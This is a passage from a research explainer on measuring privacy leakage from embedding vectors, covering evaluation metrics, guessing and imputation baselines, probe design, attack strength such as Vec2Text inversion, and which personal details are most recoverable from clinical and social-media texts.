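A probe can raise its accuracy by favouring the larger group, and one that always answered "woman" would score 60%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy within each group. The hospital's probe scores (75% + 62.5%) ÷ 2 = 68.75%, and a probe that always answers "woman" scores (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50%. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports balanced accuracies from 0.68 to 0.95 for a classifier that infers sex from vectors of brain scans, across five models and two datasets.

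Another solution is to balance the data. Liu and colleagues drew equal numbers of records from five groups of recorded race, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They report the gap from chance, |accuracy − 0.20|. Because this is an absolute value, accuracies of 0.17 and 0.23 both give a gap of 0.03. The gap is also almost never zero, even when the vectors contain no information about race. With 2,500 test records from different people, luck alone would produce a gap of up to about 0.016 in 95% of tests, so a gap smaller than that is not evidence of leakage.

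Some researchers use F1, which combines precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of notes labelled "woman" that are about women, and recall is the share of notes about women that the probe labels correctly.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all groups. The hospital's probe has an F1 of 0.75 for women and 0.625 for men, so its macro-F1 is 0.69.

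In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) inferred traits of Reddit users from embeddings of their comments. They report macro-F1 lift, which is the probe's macro-F1 minus the macro-F1 from always predicting the most common group. This lift can make a probe look better than it is, because random guessing can score higher than that baseline. If two groups are equally large, always predicting one of them gives an F1 of 0.67 for that group and 0 for the other, so the baseline macro-F1 is 0.33. Random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5, which is a lift of about 0.17.

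The highest average lift Agarwalla and Sayer found for any trait was 0.25, for whether the user was female. If the groups were evenly split, that would mean a macro-F1 of about 0.59. Their lowest lift was 0.02, for one personality trait in one forum, and they describe even this as better than a naive guess. But random guesses made in proportion to the group sizes would have scored higher unless more than about 92% of the comments came from one group.

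AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an attacker can rank people. The attacker gives each person a score, such as a probe's probability that they have the attribute. AUROC then compares every person who has the attribute with every person who doesn't:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of a randomly chosen person with the attribute, and s₋ that of a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose a probe for "woman" gives three women scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two men scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The woman has the higher score in five of the six woman–man pairs, so AUROC is 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83. Scores unrelated to sex give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, whatever the share of women.

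An attack that works on only a few people can have an AUROC close to that of random guessing. Suppose an attacker can tell for certain that 50 out of 1,000 HIV patients have the virus, but has no information about anyone else. The AUROC is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, therefore report the positive predictive value for the 100 records about which the attacker is most confident, which is the share of those records that the attacker gets right.

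### What to compare the score with

The unprotected baseline is the score of the same attack on vectors with no defence. It shows whether a defence made a difference, but not how much information is left. Measuring what is left also requires the guessing baseline, the score someone could reach without the vectors.

Suppose the hospital adds noise to its vectors. A probe retrained on the noisy vectors identifies 540 of the 600 women but only 80 of the 400 men, so its accuracy drops to 62%. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the calculation:

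| Measure | Before | After | Always "woman" | Fall in score | Fall in advantage over always "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 62% | 60% | 11% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 55% | 50% | 20% | 73% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 25% | 54% |

The 11% fall in accuracy understates how much the noise helped. Even a perfect defence would have lowered accuracy by only 14%, from 70% to 60%, because anyone can get 600 notes right by answering "woman" every time. The vectors originally gave the attacker 100 extra right answers and now give 20, a fall of 80%. The bottom row of the table shows a smaller fall because always answering "woman" gives such a low macro-F1. Compared with random answers in the right proportions, which score 0.5, the probe's advantage in macro-F1 falls by about 90%.

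These percentages are also imprecise. With 1,000 notes, an accuracy of 62% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The remaining advantage could therefore be between zero and five points, and the true fall could be between 50% and 100%.

Token-match leakage also needs a guessing baseline. The drop from 88% to 28% for sex is a relative fall of 68%, but some of the matches would have occurred without any information from the vector. Researchers could estimate how many by giving the attacker the vector of a different patient's note and counting how often the output still matches the original note. If "male" still reappeared for 25% of the notes about men, most of the 28% would be due to chance.

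Another useful baseline is an attacker who reads the full text. The text is the embedding model's only input, so the vector can't contain information about a person that the text lacks. Suppose this attacker identifies the patient's sex from the notes 75% of the time, which is 15 points better than guessing. The original vectors, which give a 10-point advantage, preserve two-thirds of that. If reading the notes gave no advantage over guessing, a high score from the vectors would suggest a mistake in the experiment.

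The classifier that reads the text for comparison may be weak, like the neural network that did worse than Song and Raghunathan's authorship probes. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to infer recorded race from summaries of hospital stays. It was right about 30% of the time on both model-written summaries and the hospital's own. A linear probe on pooled vectors of the source notes was right about 32% of the time. This suggests that the vectors can reveal about as much about recorded race as a readable summary does. It doesn't show that they reveal more than the notes themselves, because a summary leaves out much of the note.

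### Imputation and the ceiling it sets

A recipient who knows some facts about a patient can often guess others without the vector, which statisticians call imputation. Jayaraman and Evans define an imputation attacker as one who chooses the value t with the highest probability given the known facts:

guess = the t that maximises P(t | known facts)

Jayaraman and Evans used this attacker to check earlier work on attribute inference, in which someone who knows part of a person's record queries a model trained on it to find the missing value. In one test, the missing value was a person's race in US census data. Always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, and imputation was right 82% of the time. The best attack with access to the model reached 83%, so the model added one percentage point over imputation. Two other attacks that used the model were right only 6% of the time.

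Jayaraman and Evans worked with tables of records, but the same comparison applies to text embeddings: how much better an attacker does with the vector and the known facts than with the known facts alone. The difference depends on what the attacker knows about the population. When Jayaraman and Evans tried to find Hispanic patients in Texas hospital data, an attacker with 5,000 sample records had a positive predictive value of 0.62 by imputation and 0.64 with full access to the model. With only 50 sample records, the values were 0.24 and 0.50. Access to the model therefore added 0.02 for the better-informed attacker and 0.26 for the other. An auditor who assumes that every recipient knows the population well will understate the risk from those who don't.

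He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, derived a simple formula for the case where the recipient may know one yes-or-no label and the sensitive attribute also has two values. They call the highest AUROC that the recipient can reach from the label alone the imputation ceiling:

AUROC = ½ + |β|/2

Here β is the difference in the rate of the permitted label between the two attribute groups. Suppose a hospital lets a researcher know which patients have lung disease, but not which patients smoke. If 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have lung disease, β is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7.

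If every patient with lung disease gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen smoker scores higher than a randomly chosen non-smoker, with ties counted as half. The smoker scores higher if only the smoker has lung disease, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. They tie if both or neither have lung disease, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. The AUROC is therefore 0.48 + 0.44 / 2 = 0.7.

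If the vectors reveal nothing about smoking beyond what the diagnosis reveals, no attack can have a true AUROC above 0.7. A reliably higher score therefore proves that the vectors leak something more. A lower score doesn't prove that they are safe. Suppose there are 100 smokers and 100 non-smokers, and a probe that doesn't know the diagnosis gives them these scores:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
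| With lung disease | 60 patients, score 2 | 20 patients, score 1 |
| Without lung disease | 40 patients, score 4 | 80 patients, score 3 |

Pairing each of the 100 smokers with each of the 100 non-smokers gives 10,000 pairs. The probe ranks the smoker higher in 5,200 of them, so its AUROC is 0.52. In the other 4,800 pairs, only the smoker has lung disease, and the probe ranks the non-smoker higher. Among patients with lung disease, smokers score 2 and non-smokers score 1. Among the other patients, smokers score 4 and non-smokers score 3. Because the researcher knows each patient's diagnosis, they can use the scores to identify every smoker, even though the probe's AUROC is far below the ceiling.

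Conditional AUROC detects this kind of leakage because it only compares people who have the same permitted label:

conditional AUROC = v₁ × AUROC₁ + v₀ × AUROC₀

AUROC₁ covers patients with lung disease and AUROC₀ covers patients without it. The weights v₁ and v₀ are each group's share of the same-label pairs. Patients with lung disease form 60 × 20 = 1,200 pairs and patients without it form 40 × 80 = 3,200, so v₁ is 0.27 and v₀ is 0.73. The probe ranks all of these pairs correctly, so its conditional AUROC is 1.

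He and colleagues found a milder version of this in vectors of chest X-rays, where an attack scored 0.804 under a ceiling of 0.886 but the conditional AUROC was 0.771. They add that a conditional AUROC of 0.5 doesn't prove safety either, because the attack may be too weak to find the remaining information, or poor results in one group may cancel out good results in the other. They therefore recommend reporting each group separately.

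For text embeddings, the hard part is deciding what the recipient is allowed to know. A hospital's research partner might know each patient's age, diagnosis and ward, and splitting the records by all three could leave only a few people in each group. It would be more practical to train one classifier on the known facts and another on the known facts plus the vector, then compare them on new patients. The rates from Tsai and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Agarwalla and Sayer don't separate imputation from conditional leakage in either way. They show what an attacker can infer from the vectors, which may include facts some recipients could have guessed without them.

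### The same person in training and test data

A test can exaggerate leakage if records from the same person appear in both the training and the test data. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives a hypothetical example with four people and a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten records. If nine of a person's records are in the training data, the program can match the tenth to them by speed and repeat that person's diagnosis, so its accuracy is 100%. If all ten of a person's records are kept for the test, accuracy drops to about 50%.

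Real data show the same effect. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* reports that mixing each person's records between training and test data can significantly inflate a model's performance. The same can happen with text, because two notes about one patient may share a rare condition or a doctor's favourite phrases. An attacker who already has a labelled note about a patient doesn't need to infer that patient's sex, so a realistic test puts all of a person's records on one side of the split, as Liu and colleagues did with their patients. Agarwalla and Sayer don't report doing this with Reddit users, and their data contain many comments from the same people, so their results may be too high. This rule doesn't apply to authorship attribution, where the purpose of the attack is to recognise the person.

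Researchers can check for this problem by shuffling the labels. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* describes a test that assigns each person one random diagnosis for all their records. The labels then have no connection with illness, so a classifier that still predicts them better than chance must be recognising people. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applied this test to recordings of movement. When each child's recordings appeared in both training and test data, classifiers predicted the shuffled labels better than chance. Other classifiers, trained to identify which child had made a movement, were right every time.

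### Probes that learn the task themselves

Shuffled labels can also show how much a probe is able to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from its vector. They wanted to know whether a high score meant that the vectors encoded grammar or that the probe had learnt the grammar from its training labels. For comparison, they built a control task that assigns each distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can only succeed at this task by memorising each word's label.

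Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it was much better at memorising but hardly any better at grammar. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control score to 80.6% and its real score only to 97.2%. Dropout, a popular way to regularise such networks, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

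Later researchers have questioned what the control score measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model. The probe scored 74.5% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that the vectors themselves may help with the control task, so the control score may not come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the vectors allow the labels to be encoded. This measure reflects the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy.

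For privacy, it matters less whether the probe or the embedding model did the learning, because an accurate prediction about a new patient exposes private information either way. Memorisation is a problem when it raises the test score without improving predictions about new people. Keeping all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set largely prevents this.

Control tasks can still show whether a probe relies on something the recipient already knows. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it reach the right answer. A state's position partly predicts this, because earlier states helped more often than later ones. For the control probes, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes had an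 average AUROC 0.28 higher than the control probes for one model and 0.26 higher for another, so they were using more than position. An auditor could do the same with patients by shuffling the sex labels among those who share a diagnosis.

### Attackers who are too weak or out of date

A low score may only mean that the attack was weak. He and colleagues tested vectors of face images after linear erasure. Linear probes had an average AUROC of at most 0.554, while small neural networks reached at least 0.863 on the same vectors. Liu and colleagues also used both types of probe, but their neural network sometimes scored lower than the linear probe. It therefore makes sense to try several attacks and report the strongest.

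A defence can also change which attack is strongest. On unprotected vectors of general sentences, Tsai and colleagues measured token-match leakage of 60% for Vec2Text and 53% for a simple classifier that predicts which words a text contains. With the heaviest noise from their method, leakage fell to 4% for Vec2Text and 18% for the classifier. Someone who tested only Vec2Text would have concluded that almost nothing leaked. The classifier's score may include lucky guesses, since the formula doesn't penalise it for predicting words that weren't there.

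An attacker trained on unprotected vectors may fail on protected ones simply because they look unfamiliar. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, measured this by running several attackers on the same noisy vectors of short texts. The scores are token F1, which measures how many individual words the reconstruction shares with the original:

| Attacker | Token F1 | Fall from unprotected baseline |
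|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text on unprotected vectors | 0.87 | – |
| Vec2Text trained on unprotected vectors, used on noisy ones | 0.50 | 42% |
| Vec2Text retrained on noisy vectors | 0.58 | 33% |
| Attack designed for noisy vectors | 0.77 | 11% |

Retraining helped only a little because Vec2Text relies on the difference between the target vector and the vector of its guess. When the service adds fresh noise to every vector, that difference contains noise from both. Wang and colleagues' attack first uses a separate network to remove some of the noise. With the same defence and texts, the measured protection falls from 42% to 11% as the attacker improves.

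*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) notes that researchers working on image models also often test new defences with an attack's published settings, even when the defence interferes with the calculations the attack depends on. Tsai and colleagues avoided the most basic version of this mistake by retraining every attack on the vectors from each defence. But an attack designed for their type of noise might recover more, because their retrained Vec2Text attacker is similar to the one that scored 0.58 in Wang and colleagues' tests.

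## Which details stated in a text are easiest to recover from its vector?

Attackers recover sex more often than any other stated detail in most published tests that include it. They usually do worst on exact numbers, such as blood pressures and record numbers. The ranking of the details between these two varies between experiments because it depends on the attack and on the wording and length of the texts.

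### Recovery rates by category

Tsai and colleagues measured leakage for seven kinds of detail before they tried any defence. Entity-recognition programs, which find names, places and medical terms, picked out the sensitive words in each text. The researchers then embedded the texts with GTR-base, reconstructed them with Vec2Text and computed the token-match leakage, the share of sensitive words that reappeared in the reconstruction. They used texts containing personal details from PII-Masking-300K, which average 47 words, and sentences from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, which average 15 words.

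| Detail | PII-Masking-300K | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 86% | 88% |
| Country | 84% | – |
| Symptom | – | 83% |
| State | 75% | – |
| Disease | – | 70% |
| City | 68% | – |
| Age | – | 58% |

These rates cover only stated details, so a note that mentions a hysterectomy but has no word such as "woman" or "female" doesn't affect the rate for sex. The rates also mostly concern common terms, since the program found only 290 different sensitive terms in 4,244 MIMIC-III sentences.

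Comparing rates between the two collections is risky. Tsai and colleagues also measured overall leakage in six collections, without separating the kinds of detail, and it ranged from 22% to 89%. The collection with 22% and another with 87% both had sentences of about ten words. The choice of texts can therefore change the rate by more than the gap between sex and age in the table. Leakage also varied with the embedding model. On one collection, it was 60% for GTR-base but only 44% and 42% for two other models. Tsai and colleagues chose GTR-base as their default because it was more vulnerable to Vec2Text.

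The table also makes sex look more exposed than age partly because sex is easier to guess. Anyone can get a patient's sex right about half the time, but hardly anyone would guess an exact age. One way to allow for this is to calculate how much information an attack provides. Suppose a detail has N equally likely values, the attack names the right one with probability p, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other values. The information in bits is then:

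I = log₂ N + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (N − 1))

One bit answers a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For sex, with N = 2 and p = 0.88, the attack provides 0.47 bits. For age, with 70 equally likely ages and p = 0.58, it provides 2.6 bits. The attack therefore reveals more than five times as much about age as about sex, even though age has the lowest rate in the table. The exact ratio is only illustrative, because real ages aren't evenly spread and some reconstructions may not mention a sex.

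Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested a wider range of details. They were studying databases that hide a deleted record from searches but leave its vector on the disk, where someone with access to the files can still read it. They generated 1,000 fictional clinical records, embedded them with GTR-base and ran the public version of Vec2Text on the vectors without retraining it on medical text. A detail counted as recovered only if the wording matched, apart from grammatical endings:

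| Detail in fictional records | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Sex | 73.4% |
| Patient's first name | 65.0% |
| Patient's surname | 49.9% |
| Diagnosis | 28.0% |
| Physician's name | 6.2% |
| Hospital | 4.9% |
| Drug | 3.4% |
| Date of birth | 0% |
| Medical record number | 0% |

Chakraborttii and colleagues also ran Vec2Text on 200 vectors of random numbers to check whether it was inventing plausible names. The output contained a person's name 42% of the time but never a patient's surname, so the recovered surnames came from the vectors. The 73.4% for sex is harder to interpret, because much of it could be lucky guesses.

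A vector may still contain a detail that has a low recovery rate in this table. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 28% of diagnoses by reconstructing the text, far below the success rates that Jha and colleagues reached by matching hospital records with disease names. The two tests used different records and scoring, but an attacker with a list of diseases doesn't need to reproduce the diagnosis word for word.

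### Choosing from a list of values

Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, measured how often an attacker could pick the right value from a list. They embedded texts with BGE-Large-en, a model from 2023, and tried two approaches. An attacker with direct access to that model simply used matching. The other attacker assumed that the embedding service would refuse to process texts of only one or two words. This attacker first reconstructed the text with a version of GPT-2, then used a second embedding model to compare the reconstruction with the candidates. The table gives the best accuracy that any combination of GPT-2 and second model reached:

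| Detail | Texts and average length | From reconstructed text | With direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Biographies, 22 words | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Occupation | Biographies, 22 words | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Birth date | Biographies, 22 words | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Legal term | EU legal texts, 119 words | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Criminal charge | US criminal cases, 181 words | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Disposition | Emergency triage notes, 54 words | 0.52 | 0.54 |
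| Blood pressure | Emergency triage notes, 54 words | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Zhu and colleagues don't report how many candidates they used for any of these details, which makes the scores hard to compare. The nationality and occupation scores are probably well above guessing. Even if half the people in the biographies were American, always answering "American" would score only 0.50. The birth-date score may be more impressive, because if the list contained a different date for most of the 1,480 biographies, a random guess would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

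The score for disposition, which is usually whether the hospital admits the patient or sends them home, may be no better than guessing. With two possible values, always choosing the more common one would score at least 0.50. With BGE-Large-en as the comparison model, larger versions of GPT-2 improved accuracy on blood pressure from 0.20 to 0.25, but accuracy on disposition stayed at about 0.50. This also suggests that the attack wasn't working for disposition, and it may have given the same answer for almost every note. Doctors normally decide on disposition after triage, so the notes may not have stated it.

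Blood pressure has the lowest scores, partly because of the attack. Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia, which suits biographies much better than triage notes. The largest version recovered about 62% of the words in the biographies and 16% of those in the notes. Direct access avoids this problem and raises accuracy on blood pressure from 0.25 to 0.43. For birth dates, switching the comparison model from BGE-Large-en to E5-Large-v2 raised accuracy on reconstructed text from 0.58 to 0.76, even though the vectors under attack were the same. A low score can therefore reflect a poor comparison rather than missing information.

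### What might explain the order

One possible explanation is the number of values a detail can have. An attacker is more likely to guess a detail correctly if it has only two values, and this certainly helps with sex. It fits the results for places less well. Countries had a higher recovery rate than states, although there are nearly 200 countries and only 50 US states. (PII-Masking-300K may include regions of other countries, which would raise the second number.)

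In the fictional records, Vec2Text recovered 49.9% of patients' surnames but only 6.2% of physicians' names. Both sets of names presumably came from the same generator, so the number of possible surnames, how common they are and the presence of digits can't explain the difference. Some of it may come from the scoring, if a physician's full name had to match. The record is also mainly about the patient and may name them first. Morris and colleagues trained their GTR version of Vec2Text on texts of up to 32 tokens, so its reconstructions may have ended before they reached the physician.

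There is more direct evidence that word frequency matters. Morris and colleagues compared correct and incorrect words in reconstructions of scientific papers, and found that Vec2Text did better on words that were more frequent in its training data. It also recovered some words that were not in that data, probably by assembling them from familiar tokens. In hospital notes, it was best at general terms such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst at detailed descriptions such as "hypoxic" or the time a ventilator was switched off. Frequency may also help explain why countries are recovered more often than cities. But the evidence is a correlation, and frequent words also tend to be shorter and more general. An attacker can also change which words are frequent by training on medical text.

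Familiar phrasing probably matters as well as familiar words. Elaasar and Lopes exactly reconstructed nearly half of their health-related texts from an OpenAI model's vectors. Among other texts of similar length, they exactly reconstructed 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of pieces of computer code. When they had a language model reword the general instructions without changing their meaning, exact reconstruction dropped from 24.5% to 19.8%, and it also dropped for the other two embedding models they tested. The wording must therefore have affected recovery, although the experiment doesn't show which feature of the wording was responsible.

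This may be why age ranks so differently across experiments. Tsai and colleagues recovered age less often than disease, but Huang and colleagues found the reverse with the formulaic opening sentences of intensive-care notes. An attacker knows where the age belongs in such a sentence and only has to find the number. Chakraborttii and colleagues report recovering all age and sex markers from records made by Synthea, a program that simulates patients' medical histories. They attribute the strong results on structured records to how well the text suits Vec2Text. Repeated templates could also let an attacker guess a marker correctly with little information from the vector.

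Vec2Text can sometimes recover digits. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* tested it on leaked passwords, 1,000 at each of three difficulty levels. From OpenAI's ada-002 vectors, it exactly recovered 36% of easy passwords, such as "josue12", 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. The GTR version recovered none. Each password was the whole text, whereas a date of birth is a small part of a clinical record. Vec2Text may have recovered no dates of birth from the fictional records because it couldn't pick out their small effect on the vector, so that result doesn't show that GTR-base or other models discard numbers.

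A detail may also be easier to recover if it has a large effect on the text's meaning. "72-year-old man with pneumonia" means almost the same as "73-year-old man with pneumonia", so an embedding model is likely to give them similar vectors. Replacing "pneumonia" with "a broken wrist" changes which other texts are related, so it should move the vector further.

An example from Morris and colleagues is consistent with this. The text described a German painter and glass artist, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. Vec2Text's first guess had his name, Germany and the word "artist", but the wrong day, year and town. The second guess had the right year and full occupation, but still the wrong day and town. Its cosine similarity to the target was 0.99, so those two errors can have had only a small effect on the vector. Vec2Text corrected both in the third round.

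Details with small effects can therefore still be recoverable from an exact vector, though recovering them may take more work. Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names from hospital notes, but only after correcting its first guesses, which contained just 10.8% of them. A ranking based only on first guesses would have made names look fairly safe. This is one reason to treat the order in any single experiment as a result of the attack used, not a fixed property of the embedding model.

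None of these experiments isolates the effect of meaning, so it remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by changing one detail at a time in many texts and measuring how far each change moves the vector. They could then check whether the details that move it furthest are also the easiest to recover, after controlling for word frequency and the number of values each detail can take.

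Some details may also be easier to recover because the rest of the text repeats or implies them, though this explanation is also untested. A mention of Lyon helps an attacker guess "France", but knowing the country is little help in guessing the city. A patient's sex can appear in "male", "he", "his" and "Mr", so an attacker who misses one clue may find another. A record number usually appears once, and nothing else in the text implies it.

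### Longer texts

A one-token detail contributes about 7% of the pooled vector for a 15-token sentence, but only 0.2% for a 500-token note. These figures are rough, because other tokens' vectors may also carry traces of the detail. Still, recovery rates from 15-word clinical sentences would probably be too high for complete notes.

Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on texts that were unlike its training data. Token F1 was 99% for questions averaging 16 tokens, but between 52% and 65% for seven collections averaging 125 to 128 tokens. These collections also differed in subject and style, so length wasn't the only possible cause of the lower scores.

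Zhu and colleagues tried to keep the topic constant by having GPT-4 lengthen the same Wikipedia texts, then compared versions averaging 20, 40 and 80 words. For BGE-Large-en, the share of original words that the largest GPT-2 attacker recovered fell by more than 43% between the shortest and longest versions. However, they had trained the attacker on Wikipedia texts averaging 21 words, so some of the fall may have occurred because the longer versions differed from its training data.

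*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* shows how large this training effect can be. The paper tests a version of Vec2Text trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, which exactly recovered 8.1% of 81-token texts but only 4.8% of 32-token texts. Morris and colleagues had recovered 60.9% of the 32-token texts with a version trained for that length. An auditor who runs a short-text attacker on long documents, or the reverse, may therefore underestimate leakage.

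*Rep2Text* (2025) tested longer texts, but it reconstructed each one from a language model's hidden state for the last token, not from an embedding model's vector. It apparently trained a separate attacker for each length, which would remove most of the mismatch between training and test lengths. The score for shared words fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128, then held steady at 256. Scores for longer word sequences and for named entities, such as people and places, kept falling. Measures of meaning fell much more slowly, and reconstructions of 256-token texts still scored 0.68 for getting the topic right.

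If embedding models behave in the same way, lengthening a text should protect some details more than others. An attacker might still learn from a long note's vector that the patient has heart failure, but be unable to recover the ward or the date of admission. With direct access, Zhu and colleagues identified the charge in 181-word criminal cases more often than the blood pressure in 54-word triage notes. This fits the prediction, since a criminal case is largely about the charge, while a blood pressure is usually one of several measurements. But it is weak evidence, because the lists of candidates may have had very different lengths.

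Nobody appears to have measured recovery rates by category on texts of several thousand tokens. Morris and colleagues didn't test beyond 128 tokens, although they note that popular embedding models accept thousands. Many search systems split long documents into passages before embedding them. An attacker would then have several vectors from the same document, each covering a shorter text, and could combine the details recovered from them.

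### Newer embedding models

No one appears to have published recovery rates by category for embedding models released in 2025 or 2026. The recent study by Chakraborttii and colleagues mainly uses GTR-base, a model from 2022, in its text experiments. Elaasar and Lopes tested commercial OpenAI and Mistral models released before 2025, and measured the recovery of whole texts without counting names, numbers or other personal details separately.

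Elaasar and Lopes's results give some reason to doubt that GTR-base is the worst case. Tsai and colleagues found it the most vulnerable of three models on one collection, but Elaasar and Lopes exactly reconstructed more texts from both commercial models than from GTR-base, for every kind of text they tried. For general instructions, the rate was 24.5% for OpenAI's model, 18.5% for Mistral's and 11.1% for GTR-base. The commercial models' vectors are longer (1,536 and 1,024 numbers, compared with 768), but the models also differ in training and design, so the experiment can't show that longer vectors leak more. The ranking could also change with a stronger attack, or with another training run, since they trained each attack only once.

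## What does a vector reveal about a writer who never stated it?

People who review a product or ask a chatbot for a recipe rarely mention their sex or age. An attacker who has the vector of such a text can often guess both better than chance, but usually not by much. The guesses become far more accurate when the attacker has many texts by the same person.

### An early test on reviews and blogs

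In *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018) considered a device that turns each message into a vector and sends only the vector to a company's server. They trained small neural networks to classify Trustpilot reviews from five countries by sentiment and blog posts by topic. To test what the company could learn, for each one they trained a second network to predict the writer's sex and age from the first network's vectors, which had between 8 and 128 numbers. For comparison, they trained a network to predict sex and age directly from the text.

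The age labels were under 35 or over 45 for reviewers, and under 20 or over 30 for bloggers. Leaving out everyone in between made age easier to infer than it would be in the general population.

The last column of the table shows how much of the text's usefulness to an attacker survives in the vector:

share kept = (accuracy from vector − accuracy from guessing) / (accuracy from text − accuracy from guessing)

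| Texts and attribute | Always the commonest group | From vector | From text | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, sex | 50.0% | 63.9% | 65.7% | 89% |
| Blogs, age | 50.3% | 55.8% | 56.1% | 95% |
| Danish reviews, sex | 61.6% | 62.0% | 70.5% | 4% |
| Danish reviews, age | 58.4% | 63.4% | 78.0% | 26% |
| British reviews, sex | 58.8% | 59.9% | 70.0% | 10% |
| British reviews, age | 56.7% | 61.8% | 76.3% | 26% |

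In the other three countries, the attack never beat guessing on sex by more than 1.2 percentage points. The blog vectors kept far more information about the writer, possibly because the blog networks had to encode a post's topic, which is itself a clue to the blogger's sex and age. A network that only has to tell happy customers from unhappy ones can discard most other information. General-purpose embedding models also have to encode topic, so the blogs are probably the better guide to them.

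The blog figures are rough, though. The test set had only 642 posts, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about four points. Coavoux and colleagues also split the posts at random and don't mention keeping each blogger's posts in the same split.

In another test, the researchers added the writer's sex and age to the start of each review as two extra tokens. Accuracy on the Danish reviews rose to 68.5% for sex and 75.3% for age, still far from perfect. A vector can therefore lose even a stated attribute if that attribute is of little use for the model's task.

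### How traces of the writer get into a vector

The topic of a text is often a clue to its writer. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) compared the subjects that different groups raised in PRISM, a collection of 8,011 chatbot conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. Women talked more about recipes, travel and planning celebrations, and men talked more about AI and popular culture such as sport and music. Younger users were more likely to bring up job searches, and older users were more likely to bring up elections and climate change. People in the Americas were more likely to discuss abortion.

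Even a modest imbalance in who writes about each topic helps an attacker. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of texts about recipes and football, and women wrote 60% of the recipe texts and 40% of the football texts. Someone who knew only the topic of each text could guess the writer's sex correctly 60% of the time.

Vocabulary can reveal more, because people choose different words and examples for the same subject. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were more confident about a writer's politics when the text contained politically charged words. These included both overtly political terms such as "abortion" and names such as Taylor Swift and Tesla.

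A writer's dialect also affects the vector. Someone who writes "chemist" and "colour" gives the model different tokens from someone who writes "drugstore" and "color", and the hidden states of those tokens are pooled into the vector. It is hard to tell how much this contributes to guesses about location. In *PANDORA Talks*, Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020) predicted Reddit users' home regions from short sequences of words and letters with a macro-F1 of 0.63, but such sequences capture the names of cities and local sports teams as well as regional spellings.

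*It's How You Ask* (2026) separates style from topic by using 1,034 prompts in two versions, one with wording associated with women and one with wording associated with men. A linear probe on pooled hidden states from a small Llama model identified the version with 98.8% accuracy. The prompts also ended with a man's or a woman's name, but a probe for the sex suggested by the name reached only 71.7%. One likely reason is that style affects words throughout the prompt, while the name contributes only a token or two to the average. Pooled vectors can therefore preserve style, but a probe for a real writer's sex would be much less accurate, because real men and women overlap in style much more than the two versions do.

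### A million Reddit comments

Agarwalla and Sayer tested whether single Reddit comments reveal their writers' sex, location, age and personality. They converted more than a million comments from the PANDORA collection into vectors with MiniLM, a small embedding model, and trained logistic regressions and decision trees on the vectors. The average macro-F1 lift was 0.254 for being female, 0.248 for living in the United States and 0.242 for being under 25. For four personality traits, it was between 0.20 and 0.23.

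If the groups were equally large, the lifts for sex, country and age would mean macro-F1 scores of only 0.58 or 0.59, so a comment's vector would give a weak hint about its writer.

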